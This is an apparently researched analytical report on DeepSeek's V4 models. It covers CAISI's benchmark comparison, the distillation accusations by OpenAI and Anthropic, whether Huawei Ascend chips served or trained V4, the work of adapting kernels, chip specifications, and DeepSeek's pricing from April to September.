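| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
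| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

CAISI estimated V4's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.

To combine its tests, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, each with a margin of error of almost 30 points. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

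### Why the estimates of the gap differ

DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months is for reasoning, whereas CAISI's 8 months covers five domains, including hacking and software engineering. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results too, V4-Pro roughly matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and maths. It falls well behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, none of which DeepSeek reported. CAISI also gives each domain equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test each, make up two-fifths of the total, while three maths tests together make up one-fifth.

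Familiarity with public tests may also have helped V4. Their questions circulate online and can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to the kinds of task they expect. V4 did badly on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, which few outsiders have seen. But familiarity can't fully explain the results, because V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public website, and did well on FrontierScience, for which DeepSeek hadn't reported a score. V4 seems to be weak at certain kinds of work rather than overrated in general.

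Test conditions probably account for some of the rest. On SWE Verified, CAISI's score for V4 is 6.6 points below the one DeepSeek reports, while its score for Opus 4.6 is less than 2 points below DeepSeek's figure. CAISI capped the number of tokens a model could use on such tasks, which may have lowered V4's score more. Artificial Analysis found V4-Pro to be one of the most verbose models it had tested, generating 190 million output tokens over the whole index.

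CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls on chips, so it is hardly neutral. But it says it chose its tests in advance, and it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA result. Artificial Analysis, a private company, also found the widest gaps on the hardest problems. CAISI's estimate of 8 months is therefore the better guide to V4's overall ability, though DeepSeek's estimate is plausible for maths and science questions, where V4 does best.

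Neither number would have been unusual for a Chinese model. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 caused far less alarm than R1 had, and saw no evidence in V4 that China was closing the gap.

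### The distillation accusations

Two American competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, accused DeepSeek of training its models partly on the outputs of theirs without permission. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models. DeepSeek did so openly with V4. It first trained separate specialist models in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks. It then had a single model write answers and adjusted that model's choice of each next token towards the choices the specialists would have made.

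In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences. Bloomberg saw the memo, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported it.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory. Anthropic says the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could serve as training examples for a reasoning model. They also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, producing grades that can steer reinforcement learning. Others asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive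 questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through technical data about the requests, but it didn't publish those data.

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of V4-Pro's training text. That comparison may understate the exchanges' value, since a small set of good examples can noticeably improve a model's reasoning late in training. Anthropic could also count only the traffic it detected. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell from these figures how much Claude or ChatGPT contributed to V4.

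Satter (2026), in *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*, describes a State Department cable dated 24 April, the day V4 came out. In it, the department told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about using models distilled from American ones. According to the cable, such models appear comparable to the originals on "select benchmarks" but lack their full performance. CAISI's results a week later fit that description, but they would look much the same if DeepSeek had simply reported the tests that suited V4. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, doubted that the government's response would achieve much, likening it to measures that had failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property over the previous 20 years.

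The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Satter's questions. It had earlier said that V3's training data came from the web and that it had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't rule out ChatGPT output that other people had posted online, and it doesn't cover V4.

If the accusations are true, they cast doubt mainly on V4's reasoning and coding scores, which training on Claude's answers could have improved. That training wouldn't have made V4's cache smaller. The savings on long inputs come from a design that DeepSeek published in detail.

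### The August version and where V4 stands now

DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Pro with a finished version in August. The finished version scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The preview scored 44 on the version of the index in use in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the gain was close to nine points, less the effect of a minor update that raised scores slightly in early August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The preview's earlier score of 52 came from an older version of the index and is not comparable.

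Other models had improved as well. Claude Opus 5 led the August index with 63, and the open model Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with a tiny fraction of V4-Pro's parameters, scored within a point of V4-Pro. Surge AI, which supplies training data and tests models, also measured a large improvement in V4. The August version scored 59.7 on Surge's Tuesday Work Index, 10.6 points above the preview and about 7 below the leaders, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

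By November, the same August model scored only 23 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*. The score was lower because the index had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for the new index, including harder versions of Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. It no longer includes GPQA, a set of science questions on which V4 had done well. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka therefore warns that comparisons depend on the date of the scores. V4 is more fairly compared with other models on the new index, where 23 is exactly the median for open models of similar size. In April, V4-Pro had ranked third among all open models.

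On Humanity's Last Exam, the preview scored 48.2 with tools and 37.7 without them, so a newer model's score is comparable only to the one obtained under the same condition. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, the July update of the much smaller V4-Flash scored 37%, slightly higher than V4-Pro and the other leading open models had scored in April.

DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that its new V4.1-Flash was better, cheaper and faster than V4-Pro, and that it was phasing V4-Pro out. It planned to send every V4-Pro request to V4.1-Flash from 14 September until a V4.1-Pro was ready.

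## What running on Huawei chips means

On 24 April, Huawei announced that V4 ran on its Ascend chips. This could mean that customers with Ascend machines can use the finished model, that Ascend chips helped to train it, or, as many websites soon claimed, that DeepSeek trained it without any Nvidia chips. There is good evidence that Ascend chips can serve V4 to users. The only evidence that they helped to train it is Huawei's own statement, and neither company has published anything to support the claim that DeepSeek trained it without Nvidia chips.

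### Serving the finished model

Hours after the release, Huawei engineers explained their work on V4 in a livestream. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei said its whole line of Ascend supernodes was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, and credited close work with DeepSeek before the release. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists three generations of hardware (the A2, the A3 and the new 950) and both V4 models.

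vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, an installation guide for Ascend machines, specifies one server with eight 64-gigabyte A2 chips or eight 128-gigabyte A3 chips. It uses a copy of V4-Flash converted to 8 bits per parameter, which takes up about 284 gigabytes and fits easily in the A2 server's 512 gigabytes of memory. V4-Pro would take up about 1,600 gigabytes in the same format, so it would need at least two A3 servers or four A2 servers, with the remaining memory used for the cache.

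The older chips need a converted copy because they can't calculate in V4's number formats. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that the Ascend 910C, the chip in the A3 machines, has no native support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) that DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek has therefore run its models on the 910C with 8-bit integers. TrendForce reports in *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) that the 950DT supports both FP8 and the 4-bit format of V4's experts. It can therefore use the original files, which take up roughly 850 gigabytes for V4-Pro. Eight 950DTs could hold them with about 300 gigabytes to spare.

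The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's own service. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei chips have handled part of DeepSeek's official API since launch day, but doesn't give the share. Paying customers were getting answers from Ascend chips, a much stronger test than a demonstration. The newest hardware was scarce then, since Huawei expected to ship Ascend 950 supernodes in volume only in the second half of the year.

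### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek named the chips it trained V3 on but did not say what it used for V4. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. Huawei made no such claim for V4-Pro.

As Cunningham points out, Huawei also didn't say which stage of training it meant. Most of the computation normally goes into pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Pre-training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The later stages, called post-training, are often closer to inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, most of the time is spent generating trial answers, which any chip that can serve V4 can do. Huawei's statement would be accurate even if Ascend chips had only generated trial answers in the last weeks of training and Nvidia chips had done everything else.

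In a report for the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义* ("Domestic training's zero-to-one milestone matters more strategically than for performance"), 王 (2026) makes a limited claim about training V4 on Chinese chips and later a broader one. According to a chart title, Ascend took part in training V4-Flash while DeepSeek was still adapting V4-Pro's training to Chinese chips. The report later describes one of V4's design features as an important reason the 1.6-trillion-parameter model could complete its training on Chinese hardware. It also recommends shares in Chinese chip companies.

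There are several reasons to doubt that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Ascend, including one in its own technical report. DeepSeek wrote programs to make results bit-for-bit identical across pre-training, post-training and inference. The report describes these programs in terms of streaming multiprocessors and thread-block clusters, which are parts of Nvidia's design. Nvidia introduced thread-block clusters with its Hopper generation. DeepSeek could have written a second set of programs for Ascend, but the report doesn't describe one.

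The dates also count against V4 having been trained entirely on Ascend chips. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, and people expected V4 around the Lunar New Year in February. Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens must have started well before then, so an all-Ascend V4 would have needed older chips. Those chips lack FP8, but DeepSeek trained V4 with its existing 8-bit software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train R2, a planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

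Two reports say that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow companies to sell to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account from unnamed sources that companies installed the chips in data centres in countries that could legally buy them, waited for inspectors to leave, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cites a senior US official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips. DeepSeek didn't respond to questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

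The official may have had good intelligence, but outsiders can't check it, and Washington was arguing at the time over whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s. V4's 4-bit parameters don't prove that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips either. Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 4 bits, unlike Hopper chips, but V4's training software converts the parameters to 8 bits first, so Hopper chips would have worked as well.

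Chinese chips may still be able to train a model of V4's size. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations, nearly the same as V4-Pro's. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably of the Ascend 910B class. DeepSeek hasn't announced that it trained V4 entirely on Chinese chips, although such a training run would have been excellent publicity.

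DeepSeek most likely pre-trained both V4 models on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4-Flash's post-training. Which Nvidia chips it used is much less certain.

### What adaptation involves

Any chip with enough memory can store a model's parameters, since they are just numbers. The hard part is the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices or choosing the 1,024 best cache entries. Most AI developers write kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA code doesn't run on Ascend chips, so someone has to replace it.

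Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which Huawei first released in 2018. It began publishing the source code in August 2025. Moving a kernel to CANN involves reorganizing the work as well as translating commands, because the chips work differently. Shan and colleagues describe an Ascend 950 as having separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler work such as rounding or adding up lists, with each kind running its own code. A programmer has to divide every operation between the two kinds of core so that neither waits long for the other.

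V4's attention shows why this takes effort. Before an Ascend chip can score and read cache entries, it has to work out which core will handle which part of which user's text. The split depends on the length of each text, so it can't be fixed in advance. On many systems, the server's main processor makes this plan and sends it to the AI chip, leaving the chip briefly idle. Huawei moved the planning to a small general-purpose processor on the Ascend chip. In a recording of V4-Flash running on sixteen 950DTs, Shan and colleagues found that the planning overlapped completely with other work.

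DeepSeek made part of the task easier by writing many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a programming language for AI chips. In TileLang, a programmer describes what should happen to a block of data, called a tile, and a compiler turns the description into low-level code. With standard software, V4's architecture would have broken down into hundreds of small operations, each reading its input from memory and writing its result back, even when the next operation uses that result immediately. DeepSeek used TileLang to combine many of these operations into a few larger kernels that keep intermediate results on the chip. DeepSeek also reduced the time the main processor spends on checks before each kernel runs from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one.

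DeepSeek presents TileLang mainly as a way to write fast kernels quickly, and describes matching its results to those of Nvidia's compiler. 王 overstates what DeepSeek reported by arguing that TileLang frees V4 from CUDA because a developer can compile the same code for Nvidia or Ascend without rewriting its core. A shared language saves a good deal of rewriting if a compiler for the second chip exists, but engineers still have to adjust the tile sizes and the division of work to each chip, or the program will run slowly.

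Nvidia's own engineers had trouble with V4 too. TensorRT-LLM, one of Nvidia's programs for running models, contained a kernel written for 4,096 numbers per token passing between layers, as in V4-Flash, but V4-Pro has 7,168. At first, a check in the program stopped V4-Pro from running. Nvidia's engineers deleted the check, and the program then ran without reporting an error but produced garbage. Shan and colleagues found the cause and supplied a fix more than a week after the launch. A model that "runs" on a chip may be slow or produce wrong output until people have tested every kernel.

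### Hiding communication behind computation

Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 experts, which a large service spreads over many chips. In every layer, the system therefore has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then bring the results back. In a simple program, the chips sit idle during both transfers, so chips with slow links would be idle much of the time.

DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While the chip calculates one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends out the results of the previous one. The company tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over good programs that don't overlap these steps, and up to 1.96 times where fast responses matter most.

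Those programs had spent 33% to 42% of their time on communication if hiding it accounts for the whole gain. DeepSeek gives a single range for both makes of chip, so the gain on Ascend alone is unknown. The speedups compare new software with old software, so they don't measure how an Ascend chip compares with an Nvidia chip.

How fast do the links have to be? Communication disappears behind computation if sending the data takes no longer than calculating with it. For a chip that performs C operations per second and has links that carry B bytes per second, DeepSeek writes the condition as

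C ÷ B ≤ operations needed ÷ bytes sent

Both quantities on the right follow from the design of an expert. In V4-Pro each token enters as h = 7,168 numbers, and the expert's inner width is d = 3,072. The expert multiplies by three matrices of h × d numbers, and each number takes one multiplication and one addition. That makes 6hd operations, or about 132 million. The token travels to the expert at one byte per number and returns at two, which makes 3h bytes, or 21,504. The condition becomes

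C ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

The token's size h cancels out, so only the width of the expert matters. A wider expert does more computation per byte it receives, which leaves more time for the next data to arrive. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second. Beyond that point, faster links bring little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers against devoting more silicon to them.

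Huawei says the Ascend 950 computes at 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) in FP8. Epoch AI puts the chip's link at 1 terabyte per second in each direction. The table compares the chip with Nvidia's chips, at their peak 8-bit speeds.

| Chip | Computing speed (PFLOPS) | Link, one way (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 0.45 | about 660 |
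| Nvidia H200 | 2 | 0.45 | about 4,400 |
| Nvidia B300, within a 72-chip rack | 5 | 0.9 | about 5,600 |
| Nvidia B300, between racks | 5 | 0.1 | 50,000 |

The Ascend 950 easily meets the condition. It needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what it has. The requirement is low partly because the chip calculates slowly, which leaves more time for data to arrive. The B300 barely meets the condition within its rack and falls far short outside it.

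Huawei needs that room because its chips may not get the full 1 terabyte per second. That figure is the rate at which each chip can feed data into a shared network, which connects up to 8,192 chips in the largest 950 system. Epoch AI warns that traffic between distant chips passes through several stages, any of which may be congested. By DeepSeek's formula, the effective speed could drop to a sixth of that rate before the links became the bottleneck. This tolerance is how the scheme helps chips with slow or crowded links, including older Ascend models. The 910C's supernode provides 0.4 terabytes per second per chip, enough to keep up with about 2.5 PFLOPS of computation, which is more than any current Ascend chip can perform.

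The formula covers only the expert layers and leaves out the delay before each message arrives, which matters when messages are small. It also omits the extra traffic during training, when the chips have to exchange corrections to the parameters.

In April, DeepSeek published the CUDA version of its program under the name MegaMoE, but it did not publish the Ascend version. In the recording of V4-Flash on the 950DT, the chips use Huawei's operators for combining communication and computation instead of DeepSeek's program. CANN has had operators of this type since 2024.

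### How the chips compare

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor but different memory. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives Huawei's announced figures. The Nvidia figures are derived from comparisons by Epoch AI, Cunningham, vLLM (2026) and LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). The last column shows how long a chip takes to read its entire memory once.

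| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | 4-bit (PFLOPS) | Time to read memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 80 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4.0 | 1 | 2 | 36 ms |
| Nvidia H20 (larger version) | 141 | 4.8 | 0.3 | none | 29 ms |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 2 | none | 29 ms |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 288 | 8.0 | about 5 | 13.5 | 36 ms |

During decode, a busy chip reads most of the parameters it holds, plus parts of many users' caches, for every round of new tokens. If it had to read everything in its memory each round, a 950PR could complete about 12 rounds per second and a 950DT about 28. Real systems do better because they don't read the whole cache, but the 950DT remains faster, which is why Huawei recommends the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters less.

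Epoch AI thinks Huawei split its 950 line into two chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked kind that most AI chips use. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, leaving the fast kind for the 950DT. The older 910C has the same amount of memory as the 950PR but reads it twice as fast.

The 950DT computes over three times as fast as the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, but has slightly slower memory. It computes about half as fast as the H200. The B300 has twice the 950DT's memory and memory speed and about five times its FP8 speed. At 4-bit precision, which Epoch AI prefers for the comparison, the B300 is nearly seven times as fast. V4 doesn't get the full benefit of that extra speed, because its 4-bit format mainly saves memory.

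Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, though Huawei hasn't confirmed a price. At those prices, Huawei's chip would provide less than a third as much 4-bit computing speed per dollar as Nvidia's, but the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei can also connect far more chips in one system. Epoch AI still expects the performance gap to be wider in practice than on paper, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and leaves more of the hardware idle.

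In the leaked record of his meeting with investors, Liang reportedly gave a rule of thumb that 16,000 Huawei chips are equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, which pairs Nvidia's B300 with an Nvidia processor, can serve about as many tokens as three 950DTs. For training, he estimates that one GB300 matches eight to ten 950DTs. Training depends more on raw computing speed, and one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. His estimates come from a model of the hardware, but they fit the signs that DeepSeek uses Ascend mainly for inference. They also suggest that the 950DT and the GB300 use about the same energy per token, so Huawei's main disadvantage in serving V4 is that it needs more chips.

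### Measured speeds

On launch day, Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Baptista that the partnership showed DeepSeek's models could perform similarly on Huawei and Nvidia hardware. That may well be true of the quality of the answers, since both kinds of chip run essentially the same parameters. There is much more evidence about the models' speed on Nvidia chips than on Huawei's.

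Nvidia reported at launch that V4-Pro produced more than 150 tokens per second for each user on its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The company also reported 30 times the performance per watt of the H200 at similar speeds per user. Such early comparisons partly reflect how much time engineers have spent on each chip. Between launch and 5 June, software improvements alone raised the B200's output per megawatt by about two-thirds, according to Shan and colleagues.

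In August, LMSYS reported that, with tuning, a server with eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second for a single V4-Pro request, compared with 383.7 on B300s. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, even though its peak computing speed in the formats used was about 46 times as high. Memory speed, which is 1.67 times as high on the B300, is a far better guide to decode speed.

Under a busier load, with 32 requests of 4,000 tokens for each chip, the H20s produced about 703 tokens per second per chip, or 22 for each user. For a million-token text, a single server had room for only one request at a time. The H20's weak arithmetic performance slowed prefill, and four servers with 32 chips in all took 43.7 seconds to read a million tokens.

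These results are encouraging for Huawei. A 950DT reads its memory about 83% as fast as an H20 and calculates more than three times as fast, so its specifications should allow it to write V4's answers at a similar speed. It is not yet known whether Huawei's software is as efficient, but if it were, 32 of the cheaper 950PRs could read the million-token text in about 13 seconds.

Few speeds have been published for V4 on Ascend chips. SGLang's documentation gives settings for running V4-Flash on 8 or 16 A3 cards at 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second for each user, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. That is faster than most people read, but V4-Flash is the smaller model and the A3 cards use an older chip.

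Cunningham modeled a fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Pro and estimated that each chip could realistically process 2,200 to 3,500 tokens per second, with a theoretical limit of about 5,000. These figures include both the tokens a chip reads and those it writes, so the rate for written answers alone would be lower.

In June, Shan and colleagues had Huawei performance data and planned to compare it with the H200 and B200 under identical conditions. Identical conditions matter because reported speeds vary widely with the test. SemiAnalysis lists more than 65,000 tokens per second per chip for V4-Pro on the GB200 at 100 tokens per second per user. But that test replays coding sessions in which most of the text comes from the cache, so the result can't be compared with the H20's 703.

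### Other chipmakers and Huawei's head start

TrendForce lists seven Chinese chipmakers besides Huawei that declared support for V4 at its launch. Cambricon adapted both V4-Pro and V4-Flash to its chips and published its code. Moore Threads, working with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also got both models running on its S5000 card, and Hygon said it had optimized V4 for its own chips. MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX announced support for V4-Flash, which needs far less memory than V4-Pro.

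Shan and colleagues count only Nvidia's and Huawei's software as ready on the first day. They may have applied a stricter standard than the companies' press releases, or not considered the smaller firms. By either count, V4 had wider support at release than V3 and R1, which worked immediately only with Nvidia's software.

AI developers usually let Nvidia and its American competitor AMD try a major model before release so that it runs well on their chips from the start. According to two people cited in Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, DeepSeek didn't do this with V4 and instead gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks to prepare. Reuters couldn't establish why. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a government strategy to disadvantage American hardware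 in China, but he offered no direct evidence. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese chips needed the time more.

The US official who spoke to Reuters predicted that DeepSeek would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek made no such claim at the launch. Huawei did, but only about part of the smaller model's training.

Nvidia lost little by not getting early access to V4. The model ran on its chips on launch day through vLLM and SGLang, helped by the CUDA kernels that DeepSeek had written and published. But on AMD's MI355X, V4-Pro initially produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, too slow for any real service. AMD's engineers then replaced the makeshift kernels one by one and raised the chip's output more than a hundredfold within 26 days.

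## Scarce computing power, prices and the push for revenue

V4 could run on Huawei's chips, but in April DeepSeek had too few advanced chips of any make to offer V4-Pro cheaply. At launch, V4-Pro cost 12 yuan per million tokens of new input and 24 yuan per million of output, compared with 1 yuan and 2 yuan for V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave* (Lin, 2026). DeepSeek attributed the twelvefold difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported, and said the same shortage limited how much of Pro it could offer. It expected the price to fall sharply in the second half of the year, once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes were running in large numbers.

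V4-Pro costs more to run than V4-Flash, but probably not 12 times more. It needs about 3.8 times as much computation per token on a short text and about 2.7 times as much at a million tokens. Most of the remaining price difference looks like rationing. A fixed number of chips can produce only so many tokens a day. If customers want more than that, the company can make them wait, turn some away, or raise the price until some settle for the smaller model. In June, DeepSeek also limited each customer to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro and 2,500 to V4-Flash, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

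Only more chips could end the shortage, and DeepSeek had to pay for them long before they brought in any revenue. On launch day, *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release* (Liu, 2026) reported that people expected the outside funding to help DeepSeek secure computing power. It also mentioned speculation that a lack of chips and money had delayed a version of V4 that could handle images.

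### What one job cost from April to September

Suppose an agent works through a large software project in 20 steps. At each step it adds about 50,000 tokens of files and results to its record and rereads everything before them. By the end it has read about 1 million new tokens and reread about 10 million old ones, which DeepSeek can load from its disk cache and sells at a much lower price. If the agent also writes 200,000 tokens, the job costs

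cost = 10 × cached price + 1 × uncached price + 0.2 × output price

The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens. At V4-Pro's launch prices, a job with 10 million cached input tokens, 1 million uncached input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost 10 × 1 + 12 + 0.2 × 24 = 26.8 yuan, or about $3.90. Without the cache, it would have cost 136.8 yuan.

| Model and period | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Cost of the job |
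|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, at launch | 1 | 12 | 24 | **26.8** |
| V4-Pro, after the May cut | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | **4.45** |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August, peak | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | **17.4** |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | **8.7** |
| V4-Flash, at launch | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | **3.4** |
| V4-Flash, before the August rise | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | **1.6** |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August, peak | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | **5.8** |
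| V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | **2.9** |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | **4.0** |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | **2.0** |

### The May cut came before the chips

On 27 April, three days after V4-Pro's launch, DeepSeek cut the model's price by 75% and reduced the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level for all its models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026). The V4-Pro discount was due to end on 5 May, but DeepSeek extended it to the end of the month and then, on 22 May, made it permanent.

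DeepSeek didn't disclose whether a better supply of Ascend 950 chips had made this possible, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News (2026). The timing suggests it had not, because the discount began months before Huawei expected to ship the supernodes in volume. US controls on chipmaking equipment were also limiting how fast Huawei could increase production.

Analysts cited by Zhang in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* said V4's efficient design and cheaper Chinese hardware had lowered DeepSeek's costs. But V4 had the same design on 24 April, when DeepSeek was charging four times as much. Software improvements in the first weeks after the launch may have helped make the cut permanent. The analysts also thought DeepSeek wanted to attract developers to its platform, which fits the timing of the cut better. DeepSeek had just released the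 model and was negotiating with investors, so it had good reason to want many people using it.

After the cut, V4-Pro cost three times as much as V4-Flash for new input and for output, which is close to the ratio of the computation the two models need. DeepSeek had apparently given up most of the extra it had charged because computing power was scarce. The limit of 500 simultaneous requests was still in place in early September, so the scarcity hadn't ended.

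Other companies were raising prices at the time. Zhang mentions increases of up to 463% at Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud providers, and says the price of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in six months. V4-Pro looked very cheap by comparison. According to Digital Pakistan, running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests on V4-Pro cost about $268 after its price cut, while GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much and Claude Opus 4.7 about 19 times as much.

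### The August increase

DeepSeek had been preparing customers for higher prices at busy times. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, by the newsletter writer karozieminski, quotes a notice in DeepSeek's documentation that prices would soon double from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. Under that plan, the example job would have cost 8.9 yuan on V4-Pro during those hours and still 4.45 yuan at other times.

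The actual increase was much larger. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives the new V4-Pro prices, which DeepSeek announced with the finished version of the model and applied from 17 August. The price of cached input rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan at peak (1,100%). The price of new input tripled, and output rose to 4.5 times its old price. Cached input had been almost free, so the 1,100% figure overstates the effect on most bills, but the example job still became almost four times as expensive at peak. Off-peak it cost 8.7 yuan, nearly what DeepSeek had planned to charge at peak. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) reports that V4-Flash prices also rose, by 200% to 400% at peak.

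Charging more at busy times makes sense when chips are scarce, because DeepSeek needs enough chips for the busiest hour and many of them are used less at night. Customers who run jobs overnight instead of at 10 in the morning free capacity for those who can't. By early September, DeepSeek applied peak prices only from Monday to Friday, which left 35 peak hours out of 168 in the week. American customers benefited most, because Beijing's working day is evening and night in the United States.

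Congestion explains the higher off-peak prices less well. If only the busy hours had been a problem, DeepSeek could have kept to its original plan. It was also seeking a second round of funding and preparing to list its shares, and higher revenue would help with both. Some of the off-peak increase could still reflect a shortage, because demand from abroad may have kept the chips busy at night too.

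DeepSeek's April forecast was therefore half right. It had expected V4-Pro's price to fall in the second half of the year as Huawei's supernodes arrived. The price rose in August, but the example job still cost 35% less at peak and 68% less off-peak than at launch. Only peak output cost more than it had in April.

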